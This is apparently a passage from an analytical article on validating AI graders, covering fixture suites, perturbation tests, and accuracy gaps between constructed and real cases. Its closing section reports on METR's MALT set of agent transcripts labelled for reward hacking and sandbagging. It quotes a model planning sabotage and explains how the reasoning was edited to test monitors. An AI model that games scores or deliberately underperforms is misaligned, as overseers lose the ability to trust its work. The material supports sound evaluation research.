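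People had to read transcripts to learn how much the rubric left out. Human reviewers identified 30 recurring problems, half of them in areas the rubric did not cover: tracking the cart, guarding the confirmation step, recovering from a misunderstanding, and safety. In one batch of 100 rounds, the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate had flagged none of the rounds. No statistical correction can recover a true defect rate from a gate that never flags anything.

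Labelled runs were also needed to check whether the judge's notes were right, and the study is weaker here. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects and that the rubric and the gate then lost them. But they counted the notes without comparing each one with a human verdict. In a separate exercise, two annotators labelled 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, and together they flagged 16, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its 220 rounds.

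The two sets of rounds may differ, and each annotator missed at least one defect that the other found. Even so, the gap is wide enough that many of the notes could be false alarms. The paper proposes connecting the notes to the gate. If every note had caused its round to fail, the gate would have blocked more than half of all rounds instead of none. Nobody knows how many of those blocks would have been justified, and a fixture cannot show this.

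The other figures also need caution. The company was studying its own product, and a single analyst reviewed the 100-round batch. The program favoured scenarios that cause trouble across several messages, so real customers would probably run into a different mix of defects. The "one in five" in the title is based partly on a batch in which the gate reportedly caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that the gate reportedly failed nothing in the 100 rounds, which include that batch. The missing connection is better supported, because the evidence for it is in the code and the logs.

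### Running the suite after every change

Once a fixture suite passes, the builders should keep it and rerun it whenever they change the judge's model, its prompt, the parser or the report. For tests of agents, Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate and leave room for improvement, from regression tests, which check that something still works and should keep a pass rate close to 100%. A fixture suite is a regression test for the grader, so any drop in its pass rate is a sign of breakage.

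A pipeline can change even when nobody on the team has edited it. UK AISI released eleven versions of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. One changed the order in which some prompts combining text and images reach the model, and AISI warned in the release notes that baseline scores might shift as a result.

Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations for the same software. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* requires contributors to write unit tests, which check one component at a time, for any non-trivial logic, and to do a complete run on a few samples, reading the transcripts where relevant. Its *Best Practices for Evaluations* adds tests for awkward cases in text matching and for agents that reach their limits or have none. In the food-ordering system, unit tests of the judge and the gate could have passed, because each component did what its code specified.

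Real grading errors make good additions to the suite. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and the same advice applies to graders. But once a run is in the suite, it no longer counts as evidence of accuracy.

Someone also has to choose which cases to add. The food-ordering system did this automatically. When the judge failed similar cases more than once, the software turned them into a regression fixture. The suite could therefore never include a defect that the judge always missed, and each entry kept the label the judge had given it. Of the 74 entries, 43 were filed under brand voice.

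### Tests that change one thing

More demanding tests start from an existing answer or transcript and change one thing about it. Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND built the Judge Reliability Harness to generate such tests automatically. Some of its changes should reverse the judge's verdict, for example when a model rewrites an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rubric. Paraphrasing the text, adding blank lines or making it longer with the same content should leave the verdict unchanged. The harness also submits identical text several times to check whether the verdict is stable.

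Dev and colleagues tried four judges on each of four benchmarks, and none was reliable on all four. One benchmark was AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The harness edited its transcripts to produce 16 that violated the rubric and 16 that satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, while the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed 4 of the 16 good transcripts, and the others wrongly failed 1 each. Newer models have since replaced all four judges, and a difference of three transcripts is too small to rank the four. The results still show that a judge can miss deliberately planted violations.

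Even with automatic generation, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 violating transcripts, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with its edits.

The identical repeats were an important control. Dev and colleagues report that layout changes generally disturbed the judges more than paraphrasing did. On a set of student essays marked from 1 to 6, the judges' average score on the three layout tests ranged from 35% to 52.5%, compared with 60% for paraphrases. But they averaged only 37.5% on the test that resubmitted the same essay unchanged. Since the judges were inconsistent even without a layout change, layout may have had little to do with their low scores on the layout tests.

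A fixed list of changes does not suit every criterion. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision, but may raise its score for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) uses an AI agent to read a judge's instructions and work out which changes should move the score, and in which direction. Software engineers call testing for such expected changes metamorphic testing. This is useful because nobody has to know the correct score for either version of a text, only how the two scores should compare.

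In one of SANE's tests, the first text is a neutral summary of a council's energy programme. The second adds a sentence that belittles a residents' association without profanity. The second text's toxicity score should be no lower than the first's, apart from a small allowance for random variation.

A judge that gave every text the same score would pass that test and every other test in which the verdict should stay the same. A suite therefore also needs some changes to the text that should raise the score and some that should lower it.

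Tests can be wrong, so Ludwick and Hsiao check that each change suits the criterion, that the edited text contains the change, and that the expected effect applies to that particular text. Of the groups of tests that each system proposed, 77 of 133 from SANE and 21 of 35 from the older Judge Reliability Harness passed these checks, so about two in five were unusable in both systems. These figures depend on a panel of GPT-5.2 models, which did the checking in place of people. Ludwick and Hsiao had also switched off the Judge Reliability Harness's optional human review.

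They also tested whether SANE's tests could pick out the better judges of faithfulness, which means that a summary says only what its source supports. They ranked 11 judges by their pass rate on the tests, and then by how well each one separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a human-labelled set. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical. For the older harness, the correlation was 0.10.

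Well-made constructed tests can thus help a team choose between judges, at least on this criterion. However, the comparison covers only how the judges rank. A judge that passes 90% of SANE's tests may be right about real summaries much more or much less often than that. The human labels were also needed to tell which of the two harnesses ranked the judges better.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict changed when it should. They sampled 500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark whose grading criteria come from clinicians, and chose one criterion for each. A language model wrote two replies to each conversation, one meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge then assessed each reply separately. The results for the 493 usable pairs follow.

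| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the good reply, failed the bad one | 186 | 37.7% |
| Failed the good reply, passed the bad one | 88 | 17.8% |
| Passed both | 107 | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 112 | 22.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each reply would get 25% of pairs right and 25% exactly backwards. This judge did only slightly better, getting about 60% of individual replies right, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

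In a second test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the reply the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for replies written by one model and 32.2% for replies written by another. In most of the remaining cases, the judge failed the reply under both the original criterion and its opposite.

If the test cases are sound, results this poor are reason enough not to use that judge for that task. If a judge often cannot tell apart two replies written to differ on the criterion, we have little reason to trust it when the difference is slight. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but acknowledge that ambiguous criteria or badly constructed replies may explain some of the failures. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might do far better.

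A perfect score would have been much less conclusive. It would have met only a minimum requirement for grading medical replies, because the mistakes chatbots make unprompted may be harder to spot than violations written for a test.

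## How far accuracy falls from constructed cases to real ones

A good score on constructed cases would still be useful if a team knew how much lower to expect the score to be on real runs. The most direct evidence comes from studies that tested the same grader on both. In most of them the grader did worse on the real cases, by anywhere from a couple of points to nearly the whole score. Part of that drop, sometimes a large part, comes from other differences between the two tests.

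### A judge of financial spreadsheets

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build financial models from scratch. Its rubric has 129 criteria, such as whether a single labelled date drives the whole timeline. Fixed rules check 20 of them, and a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109.

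The team tested the judge in two ways. For each of the 109 criteria, the task's author adapted the model solution into two workbooks, one that clearly met the criterion and one with an unambiguous violation that took some inspection to find. The judge graded each of these 218 workbooks three times. Finance experts also graded 12 workbooks that agents had built, and the team compared 1,152 of the judge's verdicts with the experts' verdicts. The team counted a violated criterion as a positive.

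| | Hand-made examples | Agents' workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| False alarms, as a share of satisfied criteria | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| Misses, as a share of violations | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Accuracy fell by less than two points from the hand-made examples to the real verdicts, although the false-alarm rate rose about sixfold and the miss rate more than tripled. The drop was small because fewer of the real verdicts concerned violations, so the judge's misses had less effect on accuracy. Half of the hand-made examples contained a violation, but the published rates imply that only about 19% of the real verdicts concerned one. If half of them had, the same error rates would have given an accuracy of about 93.5%.

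A workbook passes the benchmark if its numerical answers are correct and the judge flags no more than a few violations at each of four levels of importance. A perfect workbook therefore fails if the judge raises too many false alarms at any level. To find the chance that it passes, Poeltl and colleagues assumed that false alarms are independent, calculated the binomial probability of staying within the limit at each level, and multiplied the four results. The last column shows the result of the same calculation with the false-alarm rate from the hand-made examples.

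| Importance | Criteria judged | Flags allowed | Chance of staying within the limit at 1.82% | The same at 0.31% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.9995 |
| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.9998 |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 0.990 | above 0.9999 |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 0.997 | above 0.9999 |
| All four levels | 109 | | 0.946 | 0.999 |

About 1 in 1,400 perfect workbooks would fail at the rate from the hand-made examples, compared with about 1 in 18 at the rate from real workbooks. The team was right to use the rate from real workbooks.

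Misses have the opposite effect. A workbook with three violations among the highly important criteria should fail, but it passes that level if the judge misses at least one of them. This would happen 9.9% of the time at the miss rate for hand-made cases (1 − 0.966³) and 29.7% of the time at the rate for real ones (1 − 0.889³), assuming misses are independent and no false alarm offsets them. The team therefore describes its pass rates as upper bounds on the share of acceptable workbooks.

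### Other explanations for the spreadsheet gap

The rise in false alarms is the weaker of the two findings. The 0.31% rate reflects one wrong verdict out of 327, so a second would have doubled it. Those 327 verdicts also came from only 109 clean examples, each graded three times. The rise in misses is better supported, with 11 misses in 327 verdicts on hand-made violations and roughly 24 in 216 on real ones, calculated from the published rates.

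The judge had some advantages on the hand-made examples. The team had used early results on them to improve the judge, adding notes to criteria it misread and changing which file contents it received. The judge also graded each hand-made example on only one criterion, whereas it graded each real workbook on about 96 in a single conversation. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from the longer task. The team could test this by having the judge grade the hand-made examples on every criterion.

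The mix of violations also differed between the hand-made cases and the real workbooks. The hand-made set included one violation per criterion, so a rule that agents rarely break counted as much as one they break constantly. If agents tend to break the rules that are hardest to check, the overall miss rate will be higher on real workbooks even if the judge catches violations of each rule just as often.

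Mistakes by the experts could also raise the apparent miss rate, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with one another. Satisfied criteria outnumbered violations by more than four to one, so even rare mistakes on them could noticeably change the miss rate. If the experts wrongly recorded a violation on 1% of the satisfied criteria, that would create about nine false violations. If the judge correctly flagged none of them, all nine would count as misses, and removing them would lower the miss rate from 11.1% to about 7%.

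All 1,152 verdicts come from 12 workbooks by four agents. One confusing layout can cause several errors in the same workbook, so the verdicts carry less information than 1,152 independent ones would, and another 12 workbooks might give noticeably different rates.

The judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 5.0% of the hand-made examples when it graded them three times, and on 10.0% of the criteria when it regraded 90 real workbooks three times. Expert mistakes can't explain this difference, because the comparison doesn't involve the experts. Either the real workbooks or the longer task of grading them made the judge less consistent.

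### Recordings cut just short of success

Constructed cases can also start from recordings of people. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built MiniWeb, a set of 65 imitation websites on which agents search, fill in forms and make purchases. Two graders decide whether an agent has succeeded: a judge that reads screenshots and logs, and a set of programmed checks on the server's records. A positive in this study is a success.

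The team took 183 recordings in which a person had completed a task and made two failing versions of each: a near miss, which stopped just before the last required step and left out the answer, and an empty recording. The judge was right on 98.2% of the resulting 549 cases. It passed 97.8% of the complete recordings, rejected every empty one, and wrongly passed 6 of 182 near misses.

Next, a person labelled 120 agent episodes without seeing either grader's verdict. The team had chosen many of these episodes because the graders disagreed on them, so it weighted the results to represent all 3,759 episodes. The weighted estimate of the judge's accuracy was 92.2%, with a 95% interval from 84.5% to 98.1%.

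The near misses test whether a judge passes failures, but on real episodes almost all of its estimated errors went the other way. Applying the same weights to the audit's counts gives these rates:

| Judge's error | Constructed cases | Agent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a success | 2.2% of complete recordings | about 17% of successes |
| Passed a failure | 3.3% of near misses | about 0.5% of failures |

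The judge was much less accurate at recognising success in real runs than in constructed cases. It was slightly more accurate at recognising failure in real runs, probably because many agents fail long before the last step.

The 17% estimate is fragile because most of it comes from three episodes that the person passed, out of 30 audited episodes that both graders had failed. Those 30 represent 2,256 episodes, so each of the three counts for about 75. If the person had passed only one, the estimate would be about 9%. The published counts for the smallest group in the audit are also inconsistent. They add up to 26 correct verdicts on 24 episodes, in each of which only one grader could be right, but resolving this either way leaves the estimate at about 17%.

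Even so, there is good reason to expect a judge to do better on the human recordings. Its reference answer came from the recording it was grading, as the researchers acknowledge. They also left out 119 recordings that the programmed checks rejected, so every remaining one completed the task in a way that passed the checks, whereas agents may succeed in ways that nobody recorded.

Two other differences make the six-point fall in accuracy hard to interpret. First, the audit used an earlier version of the tasks. It revealed eight with a wrong or unnecessary check, including one that let an agent join a meeting without the passcode. The team repaired them, and the 98.2% comes from the repaired version. Second, some real episodes may have no clear right answer, whereas the builders of a constructed case make sure that it has one. A second person labelled the same 120 episodes and agreed with the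 first on 93.2% of those that neither had marked as unsure, so the judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other.

### Real and inserted bugs in the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made a cleaner comparison, using code that describes computer chip circuits. Twelve language models read one design at a time and judged whether it matched its specification. Forty-two of the designs had a correct version, a version with a bug that a code-writing model had produced by itself, and a version with one deliberate change, such as a swapped operator. A simulator confirmed that each faulty version failed its tests, so the labels did not depend on human opinion.

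The twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). Ten of the twelve missed a larger share of the real bugs. All twelve together rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both tests (22% and 21%), as expected, since those versions were identical. Mahmud suggests that an inserted bug is easier to notice because it changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is part of code that the model wrote to look right.

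The miss rate on real bugs was therefore about three times the rate on inserted ones. This is close to the ratio for the spreadsheet judge, but here differences in procedure or human labelling can't explain it. The main weakness is that the 504 judgements of each kind cover only 42 designs, so many of the misses could come from a few difficult designs.

The study also shows how much faulty labels can exaggerate a gap. In the original set of 120 real bugs, six supposedly faulty designs were logically sound and had failed because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Without Mahmud's investigation, the models would have seemed to miss real bugs about twice as often as they did.

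### Larger gaps, and one study without an obvious gap

Other studies report much larger falls. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models as reviewers of software changes. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested whether models could find the wrong words in long image captions. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a detector trained entirely on constructed errors to look for invented detail in digitally restored images.

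The first two studies use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect. The third uses AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen faulty image a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Measure | Constructed errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review, best model | F1 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Image captions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | F1 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
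| Restored images | AUC | 0.91 for errors that contradict the original measurement, 0.77 for errors consistent with it | 0.73 |

A grader's F1 can fall just because the errors it is meant to detect are rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The invented judge in the first cheating example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, has an F1 of 0.84 if half of the runs involve cheating and 0.43 if 5% do. Constructed sets often contain a much higher proportion of errors than real data, so comparing F1 scores across the two can exaggerate the gap in accuracy.

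The code-review comparison has further problems. The changes with inserted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for those with real bugs. A program labelled the location of each real bug as the lines that its fix removed or changed. But fixes often include formatting and unrelated tidying, so a reviewer could lose marks for ignoring lines with nothing wrong in them.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on a separate benchmark of 50 real changes for which people had selected the issues worth raising. Its F1 of 0.364 was far below the 0.847 on constructed cases, but more than five times the score on the automatically labelled changes. The headline finding that constructed tests overstate ability about twelvefold therefore doesn't justify dividing every constructed-test score by twelve.

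The result for restored images is more encouraging, since the detector's AUC on real errors was only slightly lower than on the harder type of constructed error. Harder constructed errors can evidently predict performance on real ones better than easier ones do, but the researchers needed real images to find out which type came closer.

Flaws in a test set can also account for most of a detector's apparent ability. *PARALLAX* (2026) re-examined methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by language models. In four of six widely used data sets, the model had processed pre-written answers instead of generating its own. This inflated AUC by up to 0.43, and most established detectors fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for it.

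The strongest evidence of successful transfer comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), which concerns false claims in scientific peer reviews. The researchers trained a detector only on inserted errors, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews in which people had found 20 errors. It caught all 20. A detector that catches 90% of such errors would catch all 20 about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't establish perfect sensitivity, but it makes a drop like those in the table very unlikely.

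The detector also had a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to the roughly 1,140 reviews without an error, the detector would flag about 250 of them to find the 20. A detector trained on inserted errors can recognise real ones and still raise too many false alarms to use without a second check.

Sometimes the kind of mistake changes as well as the number. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that count significant errors in medical reports. On one set of real reports, most judges counted too many errors where experts had found fewer than six, and too few where experts had found more than six. On another set, with inserted errors, the judges undercounted omitted findings whenever a report contained more than one. A team that saw only the inserted errors might adjust the judges' counts upwards, which would make them worse for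 real reports with few errors.

### Errors that people cannot tell from real ones

Builders might hope to remove the gap by making inserted errors more realistic. In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over this when they created more than 2,000 transcripts in which a team of agents fails because of one decisive mistake. They matched each successful transcript with the most similar failure from a small set that people had labelled. GPT-5 then planned where a comparable mistake could occur in the successful transcript, and the model that had produced the transcript wrote the faulty step, so the style stayed consistent.

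Expert labellers spent more than 120 hours on an equal mix of inserted and real failures but could not tell them apart. They judged 47.1% of the inserted failures and 42.3% of the real ones to be genuine. Programmers in a similar study, *SWE-Synth* (2025), did little better, correctly sorting real and synthetic software bugs 55% of the time.

This is a substantial achievement, because it suggests that the cases lack accidental clues that a person would notice. *CORRECT* also reports that the labellers unanimously judged 52.9% of the inserted failures genuine. That figure is doubtful, because it would mean that more than half of the individual judgements were "genuine", which conflicts with the 47.1%.

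Even when constructed failures look natural, a judge may make errors at a different rate on them than on real ones. The labellers assessed whether a failure looked natural, but the judge has to find the mistake, and natural-looking mistakes vary in how hard they are to find.

Two sets can also differ in their proportions of easy and hard mistakes even when every case in both looks real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge catches 95% of easy mistakes and 50% of hard ones. If 90% of the inserted mistakes are easy, the judge will catch 90.5% of the inserted mistakes. If only half of the real mistakes are easy, it will catch 72.5% of the real mistakes. Nobody could see this difference between the sets by inspecting one case at a time, as with the imitation student programs described earlier.

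*Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination tests, makes the general point that how a benchmark is built determines its mix of errors. This applies even to genuine errors if the builders set up conditions to make them more likely, because the benchmark then over-represents the errors those conditions provoke.

Results in *CORRECT* hint that a method can gain more on inserted mistakes than on real ones. Yu and colleagues tested a method that helps a judge locate a mistake by showing it descriptions of similar past mistakes. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the method raised the share of mistakes located to within one step by 3.9 and 6.9 percentage points on two sets of human-labelled failures. On inserted failures made with GPT-4o-mini, the average gain was 20.1 points. The tasks were different, so this is not a fair comparison of inserted and real mistakes. But inserting mistakes modelled on a small set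 of examples makes similar mistakes recur, and the method relies on that recurrence.

A more direct experiment shows that even copying real errors almost exactly may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to detect mistakes in step-by-step calculations. They inserted errors into correct solutions and followed each error with a statement that it was a mistake and the correct step. They then cut off other solutions right after an error and checked whether the model's continuation identified the mistake.

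For multiplication, the researchers also measured how well the inserted errors covered the natural ones. They collected 100 solutions in which a version of Google's gemma-3 had made its own mistake, and had their program generate 10,000 errors at the same point in each. In 99% of the solutions, at least one generated error exactly matched the natural one. Yet the trained gemma-3 model recognised 83% of inserted errors and only 20% of natural ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognised 100% of inserted errors and 78% of natural ones.

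Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to context. Their program placed errors at random, but a model makes its own errors where it is prone to go wrong, and it may be least able to recognise them there. These were small models checking work much like their own, so a stronger, separate judge might not share this weakness. Still, the result shows that errors with the same content are not always equally easy to detect.

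### The longer record in medicine and software testing

Medical researchers identified this problem long before language models existed. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why many tests that looked excellent at first later proved disappointing. One reason was that early studies often compared patients with advanced disease to healthy people. Doctors also need a test to detect early disease and to give a negative result for patients who have similar symptoms from another cause.

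Researchers now call the resulting change in accuracy a spectrum effect. Among hand-built test cases, the obvious positives resemble the patients with advanced disease, and the clean negatives resemble the healthy volunteers. These test cases leave out subtle misconduct and innocent runs that look suspicious.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) estimated the size of the effect in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error:

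diagnostic odds ratio = sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity) × specificity/(1 − specificity)

Studies that compared known patients with a separate healthy group reported diagnostic odds ratios about three times as high as studies that tested the patients doctors would normally send for the test. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a ratio of 4 × 9 = 36. If the choice of cases had tripled that ratio, the true ratio would be 12, which could mean the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 75%.

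*Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) estimated the inflation at 4.9 times for studies that used severe cases and healthy controls. The 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so this result alone can't rule out the possibility of no inflation. By the same measure, the MBABench-2.0 judge scored about 20 times as high on the hand-made examples as on real workbooks, although one more false alarm on the hand-made examples would have roughly halved that ratio.

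Regulators have nevertheless accepted constructed cases when real ones were scarce. In February 2020, few US laboratories had samples from COVID-19 patients, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let them evaluate new tests on contrived specimens, which they could make by adding viral RNA or inactivated virus to leftover patient samples. The FDA recommended at least 30 specimens with the virus and 30 without. Twenty of those with the virus were to contain it at only one to two times the lowest concentration the test could reliably detect.

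The FDA also recommended that laboratories confirm their first five positive and first five negative patient results with a test it had already authorised. Later in 2020, as patient samples became more available, it recommended using them in the evaluation instead of contrived specimens.

Laboratories also knew the concentration of virus in each specimen, so they could deliberately test near the limit of detection. Someone who writes a transcript of subtle cheating to test a judge usually has no comparable scale for how subtle it is.

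Software testing provides better evidence for constructed cases. Testers often assess a test suite by inserting small faults, called mutants, into a program and counting how many the suite detects. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They found that 73% of the real faults were coupled to common types of mutant, meaning that tests which detected the fault also detected such mutants. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after they allowed for how much of the program each suite ran.

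This supports using inserted faults to compare test suites, and some evidence suggests the same holds for AI graders. In *DetailVerifyBench*, models ranked in much the same order on inserted and real caption errors. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems for finding mistakes in mathematical models of planning problems, using 1,266 cases with inserted errors and 6,292 natural outputs that experts had labelled. The same system did better on both sets.

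Model rankings don't always stay the same on real cases, however. In the code-review study, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on both kinds of bug, but Minimax M2.7 fell from second place on inserted bugs to last on real ones. Even a ranking that stays the same can't be used to estimate a model's error rate on real cases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat GPT-5.4 on both inserted caption errors (0.64 to 0.45) and real ones (0.10 to 0.07), but its score on the inserted errors was more than six times its score on the real ones.

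## Finding runs that the builders did not make

How much performance drops from constructed cases to real ones varies so much between graders that a team can't apply a correction from another study. It has to test its own pipeline on external runs that suit the pipeline's purpose.

### Starting from the intended use

The builders should first write down which agents and tasks the pipeline will grade, and the length and contents of the transcripts. Suppose a company wants a judge to flag cheating by its coding agents. The agents run on two recent models, often take hundreds of steps, and leave transcripts that include the output of every command but not the models' private reasoning. A thousand correctly labelled chatbot answers would be a poor test of that judge, because they would be much shorter and contain no command output.

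*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy can differ between sources. The researchers combined eleven public collections of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task, and asked six language models to separate hacking from honest work in 5,021 examples from six of the collections. Two of the six, TRACE and METR's MALT, contain transcripts of agents using tools over many steps. The four strongest models with results on all six collections were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for example, was right on 82.5% of the agent transcripts and 95.9% of the other examples.

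The collections also differ in their tasks, the kinds of hacking they contain, and how people obtained and labelled the examples, so Quan and colleagues do not attribute the gap to tool use alone. A weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on the agent transcripts. But a team choosing a validation set doesn't need to know the cause. If it plans to grade transcripts like these but tests Gemini only on the other four collections, it will expect about a quarter of the errors Gemini will make.

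### Logs, leaderboards and labelled collections

A team's own logs are usually the closest match, and they count as external runs as long as nobody staged them to test the grader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own testing, which found refusals and faults in tool use. Removing such runs is risky because the grader will receive them too. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before assembling 1,247 transcripts. That makes sense for a study of how often models refuse, but a pipeline that will receive incomplete runs needs some in its validation set.

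Logs come without labels. They also cover only the agents and tasks the team has already tried, and a new team may have no logs.

Public leaderboards offer thousands of transcripts, but the records need checking. Liu found the grader's actions in HAL's airline records, usually after the agent's own. A judge reading such a record would see the task completed correctly even if the agent had stopped halfway. Liu replayed the recorded actions for tasks whose reference solution had at least two steps. The replay reproduced the recorded score in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. Anyone using these records should therefore compare them with the agent's own tool calls in the raw logs.

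The agents on a leaderboard can be faulty as well. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper that introduced HAL, reports that one agent in TAU-bench's official repository had benchmark examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after evaluating the agent, and then dropped the results.

Runs taken from a leaderboard also need independent labels, because a grader produced the leaderboard's verdicts and may be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs in which agents used websites, each labelled for success by experts in web agents. The benchmarks' own rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts labelled successful. One WebArena rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park. The experts judged that the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3% of the WebArena tasks, but the rules credited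 it with 25.6%.

The collection also contains mistakes that a fixture writer might not think of. In one run, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped. A judge passed the run and wrote that the agent had bought the cereal.

The same doubts about rule-based verdicts apply to the newer *SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 681 runs by agents that had written instructions, called skills, for the task at hand. Each label comes from the task's own checking program. Going by the published rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, passed 43 of the 47 successes in the part used for evaluation, but also about 124 of the 156 failures. Han and colleagues conclude that judges often accept failures that look plausible. They are probably right, given how many failures passed,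 but some of those failures could be good work that a rigid program rejected, like the sentence about Acadia. Relabelling a few dozen of them by hand would give an estimate of how many.

Han and colleagues also filtered the runs heavily. They began with 1,274 runs of 85 tasks, removed overlong transcripts, and kept only the tasks with both passes and failures. This suited their aim of testing whether a judge can pick the best of several attempts, which is impossible if all the attempts succeed or all fail. A pipeline that reports an agent's overall success rate will have to score many tasks of the kinds they left out.

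| Source | Size | Who produced the runs | Who labelled them | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team's own logs | Depends on the team | The agents it already tests | Nobody yet | Agents and tasks it has not tried |
| HAL's airline records | 2,334 runs | Agents on the leaderboard | The benchmark's script | The agent's actions alone, in 68% of records |
| AgentRewardBench | 1,302 runs, 351 tasks | Agents using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5-VL | Six experts | Newer agents, and work outside a web browser |
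| SkillTV-Bench | 681 runs, 50 tasks | Agents with written skills | The tasks' checking programs | Very long runs, and tasks that agents always pass or always fail |
| MALT | 10,919 runs, 403 tasks | 21 models on software and research tasks | Contractors and METR staff, for 2,690 runs | Severe sandbagging that nobody prompted |

The age of AgentRewardBench matters more than its size. Its agents date from early 2025 and completed 22% to 55% of the WebArena tasks. Today's agents fail less often and probably in different ways, so a judge's error rate on the old runs may not hold for new ones.

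### MALT: a collection made to check monitors

METR had begun using language models to look for behaviour that could distort its evaluations, but it had no labelled runs on which to test these monitors. So it built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which covers reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking that nobody prompted | 103 |
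| Giving up early, unprompted | 32 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as remarks about being in a test | 49 |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour, prompted | 1,505 |
| Benign, reviewed by hand | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

The rows add up to slightly more than 10,919 because a run can have several labels. METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed runs are wrongly labelled. That would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of unprompted reward hacks, so METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs.

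To find natural reward hacking, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and used models to classify some transcripts. A person then reviewed each candidate. A monitor may do better on hacks found this way than on hacks that all three methods missed. METR warns against treating the share of positives as the rate at which models misbehave.

For sandbagging, METR had few natural examples and none of the most severe kinds, so it instructed a model to misbehave. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all of these runs because the model followed such instructions consistently and its raw reasoning was available. But the reasoning often mentioned the instruction. In one run the model wrote, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task", before planning a subtle mistake. A monitor could have caught such runs by noticing mentions of the instruction, which would be absent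 if a model sabotaged a task without being told to.

METR therefore had another model edit the reasoning, so that this phrase became "I want to sabotage this task". It put the reasoning from the unprompted runs through the same procedure, so that signs of editing would not identify the prompted ones. Staff checked a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits. The edited phrase no longer refers to an instruction, but it still openly states an intent to sabotage, and METR acknowledges that the prompted examples are often obvious.

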